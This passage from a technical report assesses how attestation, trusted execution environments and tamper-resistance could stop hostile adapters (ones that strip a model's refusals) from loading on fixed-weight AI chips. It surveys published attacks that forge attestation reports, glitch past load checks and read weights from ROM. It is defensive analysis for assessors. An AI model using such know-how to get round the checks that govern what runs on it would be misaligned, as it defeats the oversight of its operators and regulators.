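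Cloud companies already sell trusted execution and attestation for ordinary processors and GPUs. Since 2024, however, researchers have forged attestation reports from Intel and AMD server processors, in one case with about $10 of equipment.

### How attestation works

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out the usual vocabulary. The document is better known as RFC 9334 and comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. RFC 9334 is informational and isn't itself a standard, so a vendor who claims to "comply with RFC 9334" has promised very little. Its main roles fit the law firm's case as follows:

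| Role | Task | In the law firm's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | The chip |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware and signing key | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the values that good evidence should match | The signing authority, with its list of approved adapter hashes |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and gives a result | An auditor, or software the law firm runs |
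| Relying party | Decides what to do about the result | The law firm's computer |

Suppose the computer is about to send a client's contract to a hosted chip. The verifier first sends the chip a nonce, an unpredictable random number. The chip has already measured, or hashed, each item it loaded. Code in the boot ROM hashed the firmware before starting it, and the firmware hashed the adapter. The chip now signs these hashes together with the nonce, using an attestation key that should never leave the chip.

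The verifier checks the signature using a certificate from the chip maker, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the hashes with the approved list. If all three checks pass, the law firm's computer sends the contract. Nothing measures the boot ROM itself, so the verifier has to trust the chip maker about its contents.

The nonce stops the provider from replaying an old report, but it doesn't show when the chip measured the adapter, as Birkholz and colleagues point out. A chip could hash the adapter at start-up and sign the same hash a week later, after somebody had replaced the adapter. Even an accurate report can go out of date immediately. If a verifier checked an HC1 every ten minutes, the chip could produce about 10 million tokens with a different adapter between checks.

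Computers that rent out virtual machines have a partial answer to this. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, describes how they record files that a program opens after start-up. The system hashes each file and adds the hash to a register that software can extend but not overwrite. The usual rule is

$$r_{\text{new}} = H(r_{\text{old}} \,\|\, h)$$

where $r$ is the register's value, $h$ is the new file's hash and $\|$ means joining the two. If a chip loaded version 7, then a hostile adapter, then version 7 again, the register would end up with a different value from that of a chip that had loaded version 7 once. The provider couldn't restore the old value without restarting the chip. A verifier who received the list of loads could repeat the calculation and see whether the list was complete. This method would suit an adapter slot, though no vendor has described using it for one.

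### What a report on an adapter must contain

The standard measurements cover firmware and the software that a machine starts with. An adapter may arrive weeks later, so a useful report on the slot needs additional items:

| Item in the signed report | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| The verifier's nonce | The provider replays an old report |
| Hashes of the firmware and the adapter loader | Altered firmware gives a false adapter hash |
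| Base model and chip revision | The adapter is one that reviewers approved for a different model |
| Hash and strength of every adapter, measured in the slot itself | The chip runs an unapproved adapter, strength or combination |
| Hashes of any writable codebook or layer maps | Someone changes the model by another route |
| Register of all loads since power-on | The provider swaps adapters between reports |
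| Lowest adapter version the chip accepts | The verifier can't tell whether rollback is possible |
| Debug and write-lock settings | Someone changes the slot after the measurement |
| Key for the customer's encrypted connection | The report describes one chip while another does the work |

Li and colleagues' system already has several of these. It runs a model and a private adapter inside TDX, Intel's TEE for whole virtual machines. The adapter's owner and the client check the machine separately, and the owner releases the adapter's decryption key only after a successful check. The signed evidence covers a fresh 32-byte nonce, the key for the encrypted connection and a hash of the start-up log. Both parties' checks succeeded in 144 sessions over 12 restarts.

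The system also refused a machine that nobody had attacked. Before one experiment, an automatic update changed three entries in the start-up log. Intel still listed the platform as "up to date", but the verifier rejected the log and the owner's key was not released. This is the right behaviour, but it means a provider has to tell every verifier about each legitimate update in advance or its customers will be locked out.

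It is hard to tie an attestation report securely to a connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, in which his team tested seven ways of binding attestation evidence to a connection. With all seven, a client could verify a legitimate server and still send its data to a compromised one. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others. A vendor who offers attestation for an adapter slot should explain how it prevents this kind of diversion, because an accurate report on one chip doesn't help a customer whose data goes to another.

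A server with several cards raises a similar difficulty. In RFC 9334's terms, it is a composite device, in which each part produces its own evidence and a lead attester collects it. If a model needs 35 cards, the verifier needs evidence about all 35 slots and evidence that these cards are the ones running the model.

### What the hash leaves out

A matching hash, like a signature, is no evidence that an adapter behaves safely. Imamura, citing a point Sadeghi and Stüble made in 2004, notes that a verifier who has never seen a file must trust the reference value provider about everything except the file's hash.

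Imamura proposes to remedy this by running the tests inside a TEE too. The TEE would sign a statement containing the test settings, the results and the hash of the tested file, without revealing the file itself. This could suit a supplier that is willing to have an adapter tested but wants to keep it secret from its customers. The law firm could then check that the hash in the chip's report matches the one in the signed statement.

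The idea is at an early stage. Imamura's prototype ran a security scanner on Python code, and the paper only sketches how the same method would cover a language model's weights. A supplier could run many tests and show only the favourable results, so the customer should specify the tests. The certificate would also be no more reliable than the tests, which have considerable weaknesses for adapters.

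### What a TEE adds

Attestation depends on keeping the attestation key and the measuring software out of reach of anyone who wants to cheat. On a hosted chip, that person may be the provider, who has administrator rights on the server. A trusted execution environment (TEE) encrypts the protected program's memory and blocks the administrator's other software from changing it. Running the adapter loader in a TEE would also let a supplier deliver an encrypted adapter that the provider never sees in readable form.

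According to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a customer using AMD's trusted execution environment (TEE) still trusts AMD, its firmware and its cryptography. The customer also trusts whoever physically hosts the machine not to attack the chip. In a cloud, the host is normally the company whose software the TEE is meant to keep out, so the customer must trust that company's technicians despite distrusting its administrators.

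If the loader runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the host, the check still happens on the host. An administrator can therefore bypass it unless the card accepts adapters only from a loader it has authenticated, or does the load check itself.

Running the whole model inside the host's TEE would avoid the problem but give up the chip's speed, so the accelerator has to be part of the protected system. When Li and colleagues compared the two approaches with Llama 3.1 8B, generating an answer took 15.1 seconds on average on the protected processor and 0.41 seconds on an NVIDIA H20 GPU in its confidential mode.

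### Current products

NVIDIA has gone furthest in extending a TEE to an AI accelerator. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the GPU starts in a confidential state and encrypts its link with the processor. The customer receives separate evidence about the virtual machine and the GPU. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted session only after attestation succeeds, so a failed check blocks the session.

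Coverage has grown with each GPU generation but is still incomplete. The H100, from 2022, protected data travelling to the GPU but left the GPU's high-bandwidth memory unencrypted, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). The B100 encrypts that memory and the links between GPUs. On the newer B300, customers can share a server, each with a confidential group of GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that customers sharing a server this way could not yet get evidence about the program that manages the links between GPUs, or about the tables that route data through them.

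These reports identify the GPU's state and the software that the virtual machine started with. They wouldn't automatically cover an adapter that a program loads later. Imamura suggests that once the verifier has confirmed the model server's identity, the server could hash the weights it loads and add the hash to the evidence. The same method could work for an adapter on a GPU. On a fixed-weight chip, the hash would need to come from the chip, because the host can't verify what is in the slot.

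Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, is a more complete example of attestation with consequences. The phone encrypts each request to particular servers, and only to those that attest to running software whose hash is listed in a public, append-only log. Apple also publishes the software images so that outside researchers can examine the software behind each hash. The user doesn't have to read an attestation report or know that one exists. This works because Apple controls both the phone and the server, and because the phone can withhold the user's request from a server that fails attestation.

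In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched Caliptra, an open-source design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into their own silicon. It boots from its own ROM, verifies its firmware, gives the chip a cryptographic identity, and signs reports on what the chip has loaded. Other parts of the chip can send it measurements to include in these reports, so it could plausibly attest an adapter if the component that hashes the slot is trustworthy. Later versions support quantum-resistant signatures, which would help a chip whose root keys can't be changed. Outsiders can also review the design, unlike a vendor's private one.

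None of the three is publicly documented for a fixed-weight chip. Caliptra is an obvious candidate for a successor to the HC1 because of AMD's part in it, but AMD's membership doesn't mean that any particular chip contains it. Even if a chip does, the vendor still has to show that the reports include the adapter, because a chip could pass every firmware check while running an adapter that is missing from the report.

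### Reports need someone to act on them

Attestation doesn't stop the chip from using an adapter, so protection depends on how the relying party responds to the report. A law firm can refuse to send contracts to a chip with an unapproved adapter, and a provider with many such customers would lose business by loading one. This gives hosted customers leverage, but only if they insist on checking and want the model to keep its refusals. A customer who wants a model without refusals would accept a truthful report of a hostile adapter. To catch a provider that serves such customers, a regulator would have to receive the reports and have the power to act on them.

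When an owner runs the chip offline, no outside party checks its attestation report. The chip can accurately report that a hostile adapter is loaded, but the owner can ignore the report.

The standard way to enforce attestation is to withhold something the owner needs. In one example from RFC 9334, a manufacturer sends customers an encrypted AI model and releases the decryption key only to devices that pass attestation. This doesn't work for the base model on a fixed-weight chip, because the owner already has it in the ROM. A signing authority could withhold the keys to its own approved adapters, and a cloud service could deny the device access. Neither would stop an owner who only wants to run a hostile adapter from elsewhere. To stop that owner, the chip itself has to check adapters before loading them or require a fresh licence to run.

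Some systems combine measurement with enforcement on the device. *AttestLLM* (2025) puts a hidden mark in a model's layers, checks for it from inside a TEE, and aborts if the mark is missing. The tests are encouraging for ordinary devices. In one calculation, an attacker who altered four of a model's 36 layers had a 61% chance of escaping any one check, but only a 0.7% chance of escaping all ten checks in a 1,000-token conversation. The method would be a poor match for a fixed-weight chip because the base layers can't change, so a mark in them would probably remain intact whatever was in the adapter slot.

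### Attacks on TEEs since 2024

Much of the recent work attacks the memory modules that plug into a server's motherboard. Processors encrypt TEE data before writing it there, but in current server products the same data written to the same address gives the same encrypted result, so an observer can recognise repeated values. The processors in these products also can't tell whether the data they read back is the latest version. Several attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket.

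Three attacks in the table need no tampering with memory modules. One is Shen and Qin's attack on AMD's Milan processors, described earlier among the signature failures.

| Attack | Access, besides control of the server's software | Equipment cost | What the attacker gained | Uses external memory modules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, 2024 | Memory module | About $10 | Forged AMD reports | Yes |
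| Battering RAM, 2025 | Memory socket | Under $50 | Forged AMD reports; reading and writing of Intel SGX memory | Yes |
| WireTap, 2025 | Memory socket | About $1,000 | Forged Intel SGX reports | Yes |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Memory socket | Under $1,000 | Forged Intel reports; a pass in NVIDIA's attestation without a TEE | Yes |
| DDRop, 2026 | Memory socket, briefly | $159 | Forged Intel TDX reports | Yes |
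| Milan seed extraction, 2026 | None | None | Forged AMD reports for any firmware version | No |
| Mior, 2026 | Control of the BIOS and a plug-in device | A graphics card, in the tests | Forged AMD reports; reading and writing of protected memory | No |
| Skyfall, 2026 | None | None | Secrets from protected virtual machines | No |

BadRAM made a memory module misreport its size, so that two addresses led to the same memory location. AMD responded with firmware that checks for this at start-up. Battering RAM, by some of the same researchers, got past such checks by creating the duplicate addresses after start-up (Keysight, 2025). The timing of a security check therefore matters as well as its presence.

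WireTap and the original Battering RAM worked on older DDR4 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to DDR5, which the newest servers use. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000, but the researchers built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. They extracted a key that Intel's attestation depends on from a machine that Intel's system rated fully trusted and up to date. With that key they could sign reports for any machine, including one with no TEE.

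They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI work unprotected, by presenting NVIDIA evidence from a different computer as their own. A forged report from the processor beside the GPU made the borrowed evidence believable, so they did not have to break the GPU itself. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the team took signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine, which is serious but isn't the same as taking AMD's attestation key.

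Once the equipment is available, the TEE.fail attack takes three minutes according to a figure relayed by Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, or about 15 minutes according to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The post adds that the forged Intel report verified at the highest level of trust despite containing nonsensical measurements.

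*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent attack that is harder to notice. Earlier DDR5 interposers needed bulky equipment and had to slow the memory down, but DDRop uses a compact board that works at full speed and can be fitted in minutes. The board discards selected writes, so the processor keeps using old data. On Intel's TDX, the researchers gave a rogue virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one, and the rogue machine then passed attestation. Intel's stronger memory-protection mode didn't prevent the forgery. The board's parts cost $159, excluding research and labour.

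All these prices are within the $1,000 budget that RAND assumes for an OC1 attacker. Inventing the attacks took university teams with far more skill than RAND assumes at that level, but the DDRop team has published its board design, so later attackers won't need to repeat the research.

Two attacks made public in November 2026 don't involve the memory socket. Mior interferes with AMD's TEE while the server starts, so the processor leaves part of its protection table unset. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers could read and write protected memory in all 1,000 attempts. They also made a malicious virtual machine produce reports describing a harmless one. They tested one Zen 5 processor and consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected. Skyfall leaks data left in the processor's cache, and the researchers used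 it to recover a disk-encryption key from a test machine. It doesn't forge reports directly.

### The vendors' replies

Intel and AMD have treated the two groups of attacks differently. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research doesn't change the company's view that such physical attacks are out of scope. According to the forum post, AMD took the same position on TEE.fail and planned no firmware updates. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't fix the memory encryption in existing processors with a microcode update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic at present.

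AMD's design assumes that the BIOS may be hostile, so Mior falls within the protection AMD claims to offer, and AMD is fixing the flaw. It lists firmware for Mior and microcode for Skyfall, both dated 12 August. It planned to send server makers the wider platform updates for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. Customers then have to wait for the server maker to release a BIOS update, as they did with EntrySign.

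The vendors' position on physical attacks is defensible for a customer who mainly fears hackers and other tenants, because a guarded data centre makes it hard for either to reach a memory socket. The position is much less satisfactory for a customer who distrusts the provider, and marketing for these products often promises protection from the provider. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and access compelled by a government.

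One practical response is to accept reports only from particular machines in known locations. Birkholz and colleagues recommended in 2023 that verifiers consider this, because possession of a device makes many attacks possible. Chuang and colleagues say that several cryptocurrency projects are adopting lists of approved processors or proof that a machine is in a secure cloud. This would help the law firm if its provider rents space from an independent data centre. It would not help a regulator investigating a company that owns the building, nor would it help with consumer devices, which are in their owners' hands.

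### Which attacks could reach an adapter slot

No one has tried any of these attacks on a fixed-weight chip, so what follows is inference from how they work.

The five attacks on memory modules probably can't read or change the adapter slot directly. The HC1 keeps its adapters in SRAM on the same die as the model, so there is no socket for an interposer between the processor and the slot. This protection applies only while the adapter stays on the die. AMD plans to combine Taalas's technology with its Instinct GPUs, which have separate memory chips in the same package. These chips would be harder to reach than a plug-in module, but a vendor that stored adapters there should explain how it protects them.

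All eight attacks still matter if the slot's security depends on the server's processor. If a loader in the host's TEE decides which adapter to send, an attacker who can write to the TEE's memory may be able to change the adapter or the decision. If the host signs the report, a provider with a stolen attestation key can claim that version 7 is loaded when it isn't. The key could even come from another server, because TEE.fail made it possible to sign reports for machines the attacker had never touched. A successor to the HC1 may well sit beside an AMD processor, so a buyer who relies on the host's TEE should ask which of these repairs the processor has.

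Attestation is stronger if the chip itself performs the load check, measures the slot and signs the report with its own key. An attacker who controlled the host could then refuse to load an adapter or suppress a report, but couldn't use any of the memory-module attacks to forge a report. The verifier must also be sure that the report comes from the chip doing the work, since TEE.fail describes a successful attack that used borrowed NVIDIA evidence.

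Keeping an attestation key inside the chip doesn't guarantee its safety, as the Milan attack showed. Skyfall also took data from inside the processor. An assessor should ask whether each chip has a unique attestation key, whether the chip's own firmware can read or alter the secret behind it, and how verifiers would learn to reject a leaked key. On a consumer device, the owner can also attack the chip itself, for example through fault injection, and on-die memory offers no obvious protection against that.

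## Attacks by someone who holds the chip

Someone who holds the chip can attack it in ways that a remote intruder can't. They can disturb its power supply while it checks a signature, measure the electricity it uses, or open the package and examine the circuits. Researchers have used such methods against AMD's processors, a microcontroller whose maker paid people to attack it, and the Xbox One. The Xbox One went unbroken for more than twelve years, so a chip can stay secure against its owners for the useful life of a product, though few chips have done so.

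### What physical access adds

Fault injection is the most direct threat to a load check. An attacker briefly pushes the processor outside the limits of voltage, temperature or electromagnetic interference within which it works reliably, and it may then skip an instruction or misread a value. The most common method is a voltage glitch, a very brief drop in the power supply. Electromagnetic pulses and lasers cause such faults more precisely.

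A load check ends in a yes-or-no decision, so one error at the right moment can make the chip accept a file it should reject. The signature method is still sound, but the chip fails to act on its result. An attacker can gain just as much from an error that makes the chip accept the wrong public key, hash a different file from the one it is about to use, or misread the setting that keeps its debugging functions off. All three have happened in the cases below.

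In a side-channel attack, the attacker infers secrets from a chip's power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions. This is little threat to a signature check, because the chip holds only a public key. The threat is greater if the chip also holds a secret, such as an attestation key or the shared key in El-Hadedy's job gate. Side-channel measurements can also help an attacker time fault injection by showing when the chip reaches the step they want to disrupt.

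Invasive probing means opening the package and reading or rewiring the circuits with microscopes, needles or ion beams. It is expensive and often destroys the chip, so it is better suited to extracting a secret than to getting a working chip with a hostile adapter.

The HC1's SRAM loses its contents when the power goes off. On a similar chip, an owner who used a fault to get a hostile adapter past the check would have to do it again after every restart, unless the first success gave them something more lasting.

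### Countermeasures

The cheapest defence is to check more than once, so that a single fault isn't enough to get past the check. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) list several ways to do this: the code can test a condition twice, store "yes" and "no" as numbers that differ in many bits, confirm that each loop ran to its end, and count steps to detect any that were skipped. They warn that nobody has a model covering every fault, and that the extra steps slow the program down. The delay should hardly matter for a load check, which runs once per adapter.

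Redundant checks add less protection than a simple probability calculation predicts. If one fault works once in a thousand attempts, four independent faults in a row should take about a trillion attempts, or more than 30,000 years at one per second. *Oops..! I Glitched It Again!* describes a way to narrow the search for the right timings, which produced four consecutive faults in about a day on average. The study covered four commercial chips with interdependent checks, and two of the chips also had built-in countermeasures against fault injection.

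Glitch detectors are circuits, common in smartcards, that monitor the supply voltage and halt the chip when the voltage changes suspiciously. Buhren and colleagues consider them promising but expect some glitches to escape any particular detector. Moving the voltage regulator onto the chip wouldn't solve the problem either, because an attacker can cause glitches with an electromagnetic pulse, without access to the power supply.

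Shields are fine metal meshes that cover the sensitive circuits, and the chip monitors the meshes for damage. They make probing from the front harder, but an attacker can also work through the back of the silicon.

A certified secure element combines these defences in a small separate chip, like the one in a bank card, which an independent laboratory has attacked as part of certification. It is a good place to store a secret key, but it secures a load check less completely, because the result has to reach the AI chip and the AI chip has to act on it. Researchers have defeated disk encryption by listening to the connection between a separate security chip and a PC's processor. The AI chip would need to authenticate the result itself, which puts part of the check back on the less protected silicon. A buyer needs to know whether a certificate covers the AI chip or only the secure element beside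 it.

### The RP2350 challenge

The best public test of these countermeasures involved the RP2350, a microcontroller (a small computer on one chip, for use in other products) that costs about a dollar. Raspberry Pi launched it in August 2024 with secure boot, antifuse memory for keys and settings, glitch detectors, and a coprocessor for redundant checks. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that Raspberry Pi also published the boot ROM's code.

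The company then invited people to break it. Raspberry Pi's *Can you hack our new chip* announced a 30-day challenge, starting at the DEF CON hacking conference that month. The target was a 128-bit secret in the antifuse memory, protected by secure boot and a read lock. Contestants could use a test board that gave easy access to the chip's power and clock connections. The first person to recover the secret would receive $10,000.

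Nobody succeeded within the month. According to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, the company extended the deadline to the end of 2024, doubled the prize, and received four valid entries. Hextree, the security firm that helped run the challenge, found a fifth attack in separate work that Raspberry Pi had commissioned. All five attacks needed physical access.

| Found by | Method | What the attack achieved | Repair |
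|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Interrupting the antifuse memory's power | The chip misread its security settings and allowed debugging | Revised circuitry |
| Marius Muench | Voltage glitch | The chip restarted into unsigned code | A protective setting, then a new boot ROM |
| Kévin Courdesses | Laser | The chip checked one program and ran another | New boot ROM |
| IOActive | Focused ion beam | Researchers read the antifuse cells in pairs | None in silicon; advice on storing secrets |
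| Hextree | Electromagnetic pulses | The chip failed to lock its secret memory | A protective setting, then a new boot ROM |

The laser attack most closely resembles an attack on an adapter slot. Courdesses disturbed the chip just before it hashed the program it had loaded, which made it hash other data he controlled. If that data was a properly signed program, the check passed and the chip ran the unsigned program it had loaded. A fixed-weight chip could fail the same way even if it correctly copied an adapter into its own memory before checking it.

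Several countermeasures failed, and Cullen's attack exploited one of them. To detect power faults, the chip read a known value alongside its security settings and stopped if that value came back wrong. But when the power dropped, the memory could keep returning the last value it had read, and the known value happened to permit debugging when read as a security setting. Muench's attack got past a command routine that the programmers had hardened against faults, because the next routine relied on its input already being safe.

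At their most sensitive setting, the glitch detectors stopped many voltage glitches, but Hextree found that enough got past them to make attacks feasible. Lasers and electromagnetic pulses affect a small enough area to avoid the detectors. The chip also inserted random delays to disrupt an attacker's timing, but Hextree could measure those delays through a side channel.

IOActive's attack was incomplete because it showed whether at least one cell in each pair held a 1, but not which one. Raspberry Pi still counted it as a valid entry and paid all four entrants the full $20,000. It also said it had overestimated its glitch detectors, the difficulty of injecting several faults, and the cost of laser attacks.

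Fixes for these attacks took until July 2025. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* describes a revised chip that blocks every attack in the table except IOActive's. The company withdrew its remaining stock of the original version, but it had already sold more than half a million of its own boards with the RP2350, and nobody can put the new boot ROM into an old chip. Owners of old chips can block Muench's and Hextree's attacks by disabling features, including updates over USB in Hextree's case.

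The revision changed only some of the chip's wiring layers, including the part that holds the boot ROM. This suggests that a fixed-weight chip's boot ROM could be corrected without redesigning the whole chip, though the correction might involve layers other than the two that Taalas normally changes.

*Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen et al., 2025) later described the attacks and proposed mitigations. Muench's own attack had taken several months and many dead ends. A one-month contest with no winner is therefore rather weak evidence that a chip is secure, because the RP2350 contest also had no winner after a month. However, the RP2350 is a cheap chip, and a company selling an expensive accelerator can afford stronger protection, although a larger chip also has more to protect.

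A second challenge has gone better for the defenders. It began in July 2025 and offers $20,000 for recovering an encryption key by measuring the RP2350's power use. The chip splits sensitive values into random parts and shuffles the order of its operations so that these measurements reveal less. After almost six months without a winner, Raspberry Pi removed the shuffling to make the task easier and moved the deadline to 31 October 2026 (*RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*, 2026). In its own tests, the company could distinguish a key of all zeros from one of all ones, but couldn't narrow down a real key much. This is encouraging for chips that have to hold a secret, although one reader commented that the prize was too small to attract the people who could win it.

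### AMD's security processor

Buhren and colleagues used voltage glitches to attack AMD's security processor on three generations of EPYC server chips, Zen 1 to Zen 3. The boot ROM is supposed to accept only AMD's public key, but they made it accept their own key, and the chip then ran firmware they had signed.

The equipment consisted of a $30 microcontroller and a $12 device for rewriting the firmware memory. Once the researchers had tuned the attack to a chip, between 0.13% and 0.20% of attempts succeeded. The microcontroller restarted the machine after each failure and retried unattended. Success took an average of 13.5 minutes on the Zen 1 chip and 46.5 minutes on the Zen 3 chip. A load check that fails once in a thousand attempts therefore provides almost no protection against an owner who can automate the attempts.

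The researchers also extracted the secrets from which each chip calculates its attestation keys. The Zen 3 chip's secret let them calculate its keys for every possible firmware version, so a firmware update wouldn't make the stolen secret useless. Shen and Qin later did much the same to Milan, AMD's Zen 3 server chips, using only software.

According to Windows Central's *AMD and researchers spar over shocking attack's real-world dangers*, AMD replied that this was not a remote attack. Buhren answered that an attacker does not have to tamper with a machine in the data centre. Buhren is right about attestation, because an attacker can extract the keys from a chip bought for the purpose.

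Buhren and colleagues suggested making the attestation secret depend on a hash of the firmware instead of its version number. Altered firmware would then receive a different secret, which no verifier would recognise. But every harmless update would also change the secret. The same idea could help a chip that attests its adapter loader, but it wouldn't stop the chip from loading a hostile adapter.

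In 2023 researchers from the same Berlin university used the voltage attack against the part of AMD's security processor that guards disk-encryption keys on ordinary PCs. With practice and less than $200 of equipment, they could attack an unfamiliar machine in two to three hours. They showed that the attack could unlock a disk protected by Microsoft's BitLocker encryption in its default configuration. AMD replied that August in a bulletin, *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection*, that the method works only on individual units and with prolonged physical access, and that physical attacks are outside the products' threat model. It suggested that computer makers with an additional security controller investigate a defence for the whole machine.

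Later processors are not clearly immune to these attacks. Vulners' *Physical Attacks Leading to Bypass of ASP Boot ROM Secure Boot* (2025), a copy of an AMD notice in a vulnerability database, records a voltage attack on the Ryzen 8600G, a Zen 4 chip. A companion notice, Vulners' *Voltage Fault Injection on SEV Virtual Machines* (2025), says only that integrity checks in newer EPYC processors "may deter" such attacks, and it again puts physical attacks outside the threat model.

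This policy matters because AMD now owns Taalas. AMD could adopt a stricter policy for a chip with an adapter slot, but until it does, a buyer should assume that its security claims don't cover physical attacks by the chip's owner.

### The Xbox One

Microsoft took the opposite approach with the Xbox One, expecting that owners would attack it. The console, released in November 2013, ran only games that Microsoft had approved and signed (Windows Report, *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked*, 2026). Its predecessor, the Xbox 360, had been broken by a fault attack on the processor's reset signal. The Xbox One's designers blocked that attack and made the chip's start-up hard to observe from outside. Tony Chen, a security engineer on the project, explained the improvements over earlier consoles in a 2019 talk (Pure Xbox, *The Day Has Finally Arrived*, 2026). Microsoft's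 Dave Weston called the console "the most secure product Microsoft has ever produced" (OpenCritic, *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft’s “Most Secure Product Ever”*, 2026).

It held for more than twelve years. In March 2026, the researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a break called Bliss at the reverse-engineering conference RE//verse. He used two voltage glitches during a single start-up, one to stop the boot ROM from switching on its memory protection and the other to divert it to data he controlled. He could then run unsigned code at every level of the system and decrypt its firmware and games.

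The evidence for the break is strong. Gaasedelen explained it in technical detail in an hour-long public talk. TechSpot's *Hacker unveils exploit cracks unbreakable Xbox One silicon* (2026) calls it the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences, and Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) also treats it as real. Windows Report says "reportedly", which is sensible because the news rests on one researcher's demonstration. A second team repeating the attack would confirm it.

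The break works only on the original 2013 Xbox One, not the later One S and One X, according to Particle.news' *Voltage-Glitch Hack Cracks the Original 2013 Xbox One’s Boot ROM*. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* describes campaigns of roughly 100,000 to millions of restarts, guided by side-channel measurements, to find the right timing for the glitch.

Twelve years is longer than most people will want to run a 2026 language model, so a lock as good as the Xbox One's would probably be enough for a consumer device with an adapter slot. We can't tell from one console how much of that time was due to the design. OpenCritic notes that the Xbox One sold rather poorly, and a less popular console may have attracted fewer attackers. Still, the Xbox One is the best public evidence that a company can protect a mass-market chip from its owners for years, provided it makes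 that a goal from the start.

### Breaking one chip or all of them

TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* says that the Xbox One attack can't be patched but also can't be mass-replicated, since each console needs work on its circuit board. The published attacks differ in how much work each further chip takes and in what one success gives to everyone else:

| Case | Work needed on each further chip | What one success can give everybody |
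|---|---|---|
| RP2350, four fault attacks | The fault | Any secret that all the chips share |
| RP2350, antifuse reading | Laboratory work | Any secret that all the chips share |
| AMD servers, altered firmware | The fault, at each start-up | Knowledge of the boot ROM |
| AMD servers, stolen attestation key | None | Forged reports for other machines |
| AMD PCs, disk encryption | Two to three hours | Nothing directly, as each chip's secret is unique |
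| Xbox One | Soldering and a double fault | Decrypted firmware and games |

Most of these attacks can be repeated, but only with a lot of work. The stolen AMD attestation key is the exception. The boot ROM software flaws in iPhones and the Nintendo Switch were easier to exploit, because anyone with the device could do so by running a program.

Attacks also take less work once somebody has done the research. Buhren and colleagues needed hours to prepare each processor, and then a microcontroller small enough to fit inside the server ran the rest of the attack. The 2023 attack took two to three hours per machine. At that rate, one person working full-time would need between a year and eighteen months to alter a thousand chips. That would deter most owners, but not a criminal group with the $1 million budget of RAND's OC3 category.

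A laborious attack can also reveal information that makes an easier one possible. Buhren and colleagues used their access to copy the boot ROM from every processor they attacked, and reading Milan's showed them how the chip encrypts its firmware. Shen and Qin's later attack exploited that same encryption and needed no tools. The decrypted Xbox firmware could similarly help people find software flaws. A vendor should therefore expect the load check's code to become public, and a lock that relies on that code staying secret is weak.

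The vendor can control whether the chips share a secret, so an assessor should ask for a list of every secret on the chip, stating whether each one is different on every unit.

### Reading the weights out of ROM

The weights of an unreleased model are a secret shared by every chip that holds it. This secret is very valuable because an attacker who reads the weights from one chip's mask ROM has the model permanently.

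Mask ROM doesn't hide data well. It stores data as a physical pattern in the chip's layers, so someone who strips away and images those layers can in principle recover it. In its account of its challenge, Raspberry Pi says antifuse memory is widely considered significantly harder to read than flash memory or mask ROM. IOActive then partly read the antifuses, although Raspberry Pi describes that work as painstaking and expensive.

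The main obstacle is the amount of data. At 3 to 6 bits per weight, the HC1's eight billion weights come to between 24 and 48 billion bits, compared with about half a million in a 64-kilobyte boot ROM. An attacker would have to image tens of thousands of times as many bits, at the scale of a 6-nanometre process, and work out which feature corresponds to which weight. For a model spread over 35 different chips, they would have to do this 35 times. But the copy needn't be perfect. Language models still work when their weights are rounded to a few bits, so they would probably still work with some reading errors too.

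Nobody appears to have published an attack on a ROM of this size, so any cost estimate is a guess. A hobbyist surely could not carry one out. RAND's OC4 attackers, who have 100 people and $10 million, may well be able to, and a state or a rival company could consider that budget cheap compared with training a frontier model.

Imaging may not be the easiest way to read the ROM. Buhren and colleagues copied AMD's boot ROMs without a microscope, using code they had forced onto the chip. Cullen's attack on the RP2350 restored debugging functions that the owner was supposed to have lost. A vendor planning to put secret weights in silicon should be able to say whether any test or debugging function can read the ROM, and what stops an owner from switching it back on.
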